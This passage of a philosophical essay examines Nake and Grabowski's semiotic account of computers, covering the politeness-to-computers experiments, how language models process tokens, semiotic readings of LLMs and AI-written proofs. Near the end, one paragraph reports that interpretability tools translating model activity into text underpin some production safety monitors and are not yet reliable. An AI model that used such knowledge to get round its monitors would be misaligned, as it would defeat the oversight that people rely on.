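Nake and Grabowski also claimed to have explained the "bewildering habit" of attributing human behaviour to computers. On their account, people replace the machine's fixed meaning with an open one so quickly that they don't notice the change, which makes the computer seem similar to a human being.

Psychologists had been studying such behaviour since the early 1990s. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people treat computers and other media according to the rules of social life. One of these rules is to be polite to people who ask about themselves. If an author rings a reader to ask about the author's own book, the reader will probably call it fine, but may be less kind if somebody else asks.

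Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether the rule extends to machines. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer and then assessed its performance. One group gave their assessments on the same computer, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. The first group's assessments were more positive and more uniform than those of either other group. A second experiment with thirty people and talking computers had the same result.

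In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment without the paper questionnaire. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the proportion of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked 12 questions. It told everyone that they had answered eight correctly, and it praised its own teaching. The program avoided the word "I" and any language that suggested emotions. The participants rated how well 21 descriptions, such as "friendly" and "competent", fitted the sessions.

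| | Original experiment | Heyselaar's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the two computer groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Variation in answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Variation in answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The difference had disappeared. If the original effect was as large as it appeared, chance is unlikely to explain the failure. The original statistics imply a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, and Heyselaar recruited enough people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. Heyselaar suggested that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Alternatively, the original result may have been a fluke or an exaggeration, since each group had ten people. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed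 that the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both.

Neither experiment included a human interviewer, so neither could show that people treat computers as they treat each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) made that comparison and found that participants tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

These results are a problem for Nake and Grabowski's explanation. On their theory, a user in 2022 turned signals into signs exactly as a user in the early 1990s did. If people used to be polite to desktop computers and no longer are, something else must have changed, such as their familiarity with the machines. The rapid change of meaning may be necessary for treating a computer as human, but it cannot be sufficient. Nake and Grabowski could reply that they were explaining a belief about computers, whereas Nass and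 colleagues measured behaviour that Reeves and Nass considered automatic and unconscious. This distinction is fair, but it also means that the politeness experiments cannot support Nake and Grabowski's explanation.

The original experiment also bears on whether users are responding to the absent programmer. Both groups assessed the same program, written by the same people, so anyone who had the programmers' feelings in mind would have been equally polite at both computers. If the original finding was sound, the participants were responding to the machine in front of them. This is compatible with Nake's 1984 claim, which concerns who the partners really are, because he thought that users were often mistaken about that.

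### What designers can arrange

Nake and Grabowski used educational software to illustrate a practical consequence of the coupling of sign and signal processes. The makers of such software usually work hard to produce particular learning effects. Nake and Grabowski considered producing them "virtually impossible", because programmers provide only the signals, the constant part of an unlimited number of future sign processes. Designers can, however, arrange likely events. For example, they could build in a surprise and be fairly sure that learners would be surprised, but they could not predict what the learners would learn from it.

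Suppose a geometry program lets pupils drag the top corner of a triangle along a line parallel to the base. The triangle leans over until it is long and thin, but its displayed area does not change. Most pupils will be surprised. One may realise that the area depends only on the base and the height, another may decide that the program is broken, and a third may keep dragging to see how thin the triangle can get.

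Even so, "virtually impossible" is too strong. If designers can be fairly sure that learners will be surprised, they can predict part of an interpretation, so openness must be a matter of degree. They can also predict averages. Most people who practise with a typing tutor will type faster, although nobody knows what each of them will think about while practising. The uncertainty is also not peculiar to computers, since a teacher at a blackboard cannot predict what each pupil will learn. The teacher can, however, ask the second pupil why the program seems broken.

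Nake and Grabowski recommended scepticism about direct influence and called designing for interaction "an activity of humbleness". They wanted designers to welcome the openness of the situation because it gives people room to use their own abilities instead of forcing them to comply with a machine. In the triangle example, this might mean letting the third pupil keep dragging the corner instead of locking the screen until the pupil enters the correct formula.

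## What the argument shows about chatbots and language models

A chatbot is a harder case for Nake and Grabowski than a deletion prompt because it answers in ordinary sentences that no programmer wrote. Their 2001 paper predates today's language models but includes a short argument about artificial intelligence in general.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2001 paper

Nake and Grabowski called artificial intelligence a "non-issue" because computers handle data and never knowledge. But in a footnote, they acknowledged that the research had often produced good software despite its advocates' exaggerated claims, and suggested that their analysis might explain why.

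They also claimed that computers will never think in any comprehensive sense, though they granted that computers function as if they were thinking. People, unlike machines, are evolved living creatures, with bodies, minds and "an innate interest to stay alive". They cited *Mind over Machine* (1986) by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but declined to enter the debate.

The word "never" therefore depends on a premise about life that the analysis of signs does not supply. According to that analysis, only the form of a word enters a computer. At most, this shows that a machine of this kind does not interpret the word. It leaves open whether a machine that works differently could.

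Some of Nake and Grabowski's reasons are better than others. They cannot count the fact that people have minds as a reason, because the dispute is over whether a machine could have one. People evolved and computers were made in factories, but this difference in history needs a further argument to connect it with thinking. The interest in staying alive is a more promising reason. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she may lose her flat, so the word "refused" matters to her, whereas nothing can go badly for her word processor. On this view, only a being with something at stake can take a sign to mean something. One might object that people also interpret crossword clues, which have no bearing on their survival, but Nake and Grabowski could answer that only a creature with interests would bother to do so.

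### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot, "How do I ask for a loan from my bank?" The program first cuts her question into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. Krämer (2025) noted in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* that tokens also include blank spaces. Speakers do not pause between all their words, so the spaces show that the model works on writing, not speech.

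The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. The following steps change it by mixing in the vectors of other words. In a toy model with only two numbers per word, the first might stand for money and the second for water. Let "bank" be (0.5, 0.5), "loan" (1, 0) and "river" (0, 1), and suppose that the mixture takes 60 per cent from the word itself and 40 per cent from its neighbour:

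"loan … bank": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)

"river … bank": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

The same word now has two different vectors. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and most of these numbers have no such simple label. The models calculate the proportions of the mixture from the vectors themselves and repeat the process through many layers. Krämer's example is the German word *Bank*, which can mean a financial institution or a bench. Nearby words such as "customer" and "credit" make the first meaning more likely, while "pond" and "trees" favor the second.

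From the final vector, the model calculates a score z for every token that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

If the only candidates were "Start", "First" and "Ask", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 selects "Start", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "First", and a higher one selects "Ask". If it draws 0.71, the answer begins with "First". The program adds this token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

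Eventually the woman reads, "First, work out how much you need." She may find this helpful, or patronising because she did it weeks ago.

### What still holds and what does not

Two of Nake and Grabowski's premises apply to the chatbot unchanged. The first is that only coded form enters the machine, so her fear of losing the flat affects the answer only if she types something that reflects it. The second is that every step is a computation. *From grammar to text* (Valle, 2025) likewise describes deep-learning applications as standard computer programs that run on the usual architecture.

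Nake has an answer to the apparent exception of the random draw. In DAM's *Think the Image, Don't Make it!*, a conversation recorded at a Berlin gallery in September 2025, he explained that a computer generates "random" numbers by formulas. The numbers seem random only to people who don't know the formulas. A chatbot that starts from the same number and does exactly the same arithmetic will therefore give the same answer again. A program can also take its numbers from physical noise, which no formula in the program determines, but this does little to show that a chatbot interprets a question, since choosing at random is not a way of interpreting one.

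Other parts of the 2001 description fit less well, such as Nake and Grabowski's phrase "prescribed determination of meaning". In the earlier example of a word processor, a designer decided that the four numbers for "help" would open a manual, but nobody decided what "bank" would do in a language model. Programmers wrote a training procedure that adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and people then rated its answers. The word still has a causal interpretant, in the sense of an operation that it triggers.

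The operation also varies with the sentence, as the two vectors for "bank" show. Nake and Grabowski could keep their definition by treating the whole conversation so far as the signal. Each conversation leads to exactly one set of probabilities, so its causal interpretant is fixed. But most conversations of any length occur only once, so this fixed meaning is much less like that of a delete key, which stays the same over many uses.

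Nake and Grabowski also remark that the meaning of a signal cannot be debated. If the chatbot's answer is about mortgages and the woman wanted money from a food bank, she can say so, and the next answer will probably be about food banks. The deletion program gave her only two buttons. Chatbots often, though not always, recover from a misunderstanding, and this was the most useful candidate for what computer use lacks. Nake and Grabowski could reply that she has merely supplied more input, not debated anything, and that the program processes this input as rigidly as before. That is true of the mechanism, but from her side the exchange now has a feature of conversation whose absence she could once have noticed.

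The absent programmers are also harder to identify in the chatbot's case. Nake's 1984 account describes a user taking up a broken dialogue with the people who prepared the questions and answers. It fits the deletion prompt because somebody wrote that prompt. Countless writers influenced the chatbot's sentence about working out how much she needs, but none of them wrote it for her.

### Is complex determination still determination?

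The best reply on Nake and Grabowski's behalf is that complexity makes no difference. A model may perform billions of multiplications for each token, but none of them leaves room for choice. People build such models without choosing the results in advance, but once the numbers are in place, the machine can only carry out the calculation.

I think this reply succeeds against anyone who infers freedom from complexity. But it makes the thesis depend on determination alone, and it is not obvious that human beings escape determination. A neuroscientist may believe that every state of the woman's brain follows from earlier states and from what reaches her senses. Nake and Grabowski did not argue against this belief. They wrote that the *experience* of freedom is the essence of interpretation. Someone can have this experience even if her brain is as determined as a pocket calculator.

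Following tokens through a model cannot show whether anything in a chatbot has such an experience. The 2001 paper answers that question only through its premise about living bodies. Readers who accept the premise can apply the thesis to chatbots almost unchanged, but without it the analysis shows only that chatbots compute, which both sides already accept.

### Semiotic accounts of language models

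Several semioticians and philosophers wrote about language models in 2025. In *Not Minds, but Signs*, Picca (2025) proposed treating the models as "semiotic machines" that recombine signs, rather than as minds. In Peirce's terms, a model produces representamens but has no access to their objects through experience or a body, and the interpretants arise when people read the output. Picca also described the prompt as a sign that shapes the answer, as when a user asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence as a stand-up routine for teenagers.

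Picca's account is close to Nake and Grabowski's, but it leaves out the second interpretant. One of his own examples shows why this matters. When he had ChatGPT rewrite the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in digital slang, the lost "straight path" became a faulty GPS. A GPS does for a modern traveller roughly what the path did for Dante's pilgrim, whereas a faulty toaster would have made no sense. If all the meaning came from the reader, nothing would explain why the choice is apt. Picca can explain it by the statistical associations that the model learned, but those associations then function partly as an interpretant, since they lead from one sign to another with a similar role. Picca partly concedes this by calling the result an act of cultural translation.

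Krämer came closer to the idea of the algorithmic sign. On her account, people and machines now share the medium of everyday written language, but people read meaningful words and sentences, while machines calculate with tokens that have no meaning. She compared this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, where the same lines show both animals.

She did not regard the machine's side as a mere loss, however. She argued that handling signs without interpreting them has always been productive, and that people do it too. A pupil can multiply long numbers on paper by following the tables, without thinking about what the numbers stand for. This is a good objection to Nake and Grabowski's claim that people cannot help reading signals as signs. For a few minutes, the pupil carries out something very like a signal process. (He can also stop and ask what the sum is for.)

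Krämer called chatbots "meaning-blind", which is hard to combine with her statement that language models belong to software that develops non-human forms of meaning and understanding. Nake and Grabowski's older term "causal interpretant" helps here because it describes a kind of meaning that requires no understanding. The term would also suit her example of a model that works out the distance from Palermo to Berlin from texts that never state it. She cited no experiment for this example, but it illustrates how training can produce a result that no programmer entered and no single text contains.

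Paolucci (2025), in *The myth of meaning*, rejected the assumption, shared by all three, that human meaning is the standard for judging machines. He called meaning "a limitation of the human being". The optic nerve can carry between 100 million and a billion bits per second, while estimates for perception are generally below 100. People have to discard nearly everything, and in his view meaning is how they select what to keep. ChatGPT can work directly on the forms of signs without discarding so much of the culture stored in them, so it doesn't need meaning.

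The argument has a gap, because language models also select. Training compresses a body of text into a much smaller set of numbers, and each step of an answer selects one token from many thousands. If meaning is whatever does the selecting, then models have meaning too. Paolucci needs a further reason why only human selection counts.

His view of human speech is a more serious challenge. He argued that speakers also assemble their sentences from norms, clichés and things that others have said, and that what they say only seems to be entirely their own. Engineers and mathematicians who worked with him told him that his 2020 book on this subject, written before ChatGPT, seemed to describe how generative AI works. If he is right, the intentional interpretant is less open than Nake and Grabowski supposed. But people can still mean something by a sentence assembled from borrowed parts, as when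 they send a standard letter of condolence.

Paolucci also asked ChatGPT whether it could think. It replied that it had no consciousness and so could not think as humans do. He wondered why its makers had trained it to follow Searle's view of thought rather than Turing's. A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence, because different training might have led ChatGPT to say that it could think.

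None of these three papers lists Nake in its references, and neither does Thibault and Allois's *A step-by-step semiotic understanding of LLMs and chatbots through interdisciplinary dialogue*, published in December 2025. Thibault and Allois warned against treating the technology as human and presented it as a tool that supports human writing, though they also proposed the concept of *intentio machinae*, "the intention of the machine". The absence of Nake from the references suggests that the newer accounts reached views similar to Nake and Grabowski's largely independently. This agreement gives the distinction between human reading and machine processing some support, but not much, because several of the accounts share Peirce as a source.

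### Nake's later remarks on AI

*An Interview with Frieder Nake* (Amerika, 2022) appeared in August, nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT. In it, Nake called artificial intelligence "a specific case of computability" and said that intelligence is more than computability. He said he feels insulted whenever someone compares the brain to a computer, because the brain is "only life" and the machine has none.

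He also said that the computer's capability of interpreting is "just zero". This is a stronger claim than he made in 2001, when he still allowed machines a trivial kind of interpretation. If the capability is zero, it is hard to see why the causal interpretant should be called an interpretant. He may have been speaking loosely, since he said in the same answer that he still liked to call the computer a semiotic machine.

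In Le Random's *Frieder Nake on “Machinic” Miracles* (2024), the interviewer asked Nake how cybernetics relates to art made with neural networks. He talked about cybernetics and Noam Chomsky's generative grammar but did not discuss the networks. He admitted that he was not familiar with the technology behind complex works in current gallery shows. As "a little provocation", he described randomness as the machine's counterpart to human intuition. In the 2025 conversation, he said that intuition is possible only in living organisms.

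Nake does not apply the two interpretants to a language model in any of these interviews. When he explained why machines will never match people, he appealed to life, as he and Grabowski had done in 2001.

### Theorems and internal states

AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026) that an Anthropic model had settled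 that problem by finding a counterexample.

These results are incompatible with any reading of the 2001 paper that limits a machine handling only data to routine work. They also make "prescribed" look even less apt, since nobody knew the proofs beforehand. But Nake and Grabowski assigned the correctness of algorithms to syntactics, the dimension of form, and the correctness of a proof also depends on its form. Both results come with versions for computer proof checkers, which check each step without needing any idea of why people care about the proof. Nake and Grabowski could accept every line and still deny that the machine had knowledge, because they tied knowledge to users and their purposes, so whether a computer has "knowledge" in their sense no longer indicates much about what it can do.

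A different kind of evidence concerns what happens inside the models. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving manageable. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already builds some of its production monitors on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

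If the translations are even partly right, a model's internal states carry information about more than the shapes of words. Nake and Grabowski could object that the researchers who read the translations supply the meaning, just as a doctor learns a patient's temperature from a thermometer that understands nothing. But a language model, unlike a thermometer, uses its own internal states. In the toy model, (0.7, 0.3) makes words about money more likely in the rest of the answer, and (0.3, 0.7) does the same for words about water. This is good evidence that the states have content in Newell and Simon's sense, in which a system's behaviour depends on what an expression designates.

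Neither it nor the theorems are evidence of an experience of freedom. With a perfect translation of the vector for "bank", researchers could learn that the model was processing a question about loans, but they still would not know whether it mattered to the model if the woman lost her flat.
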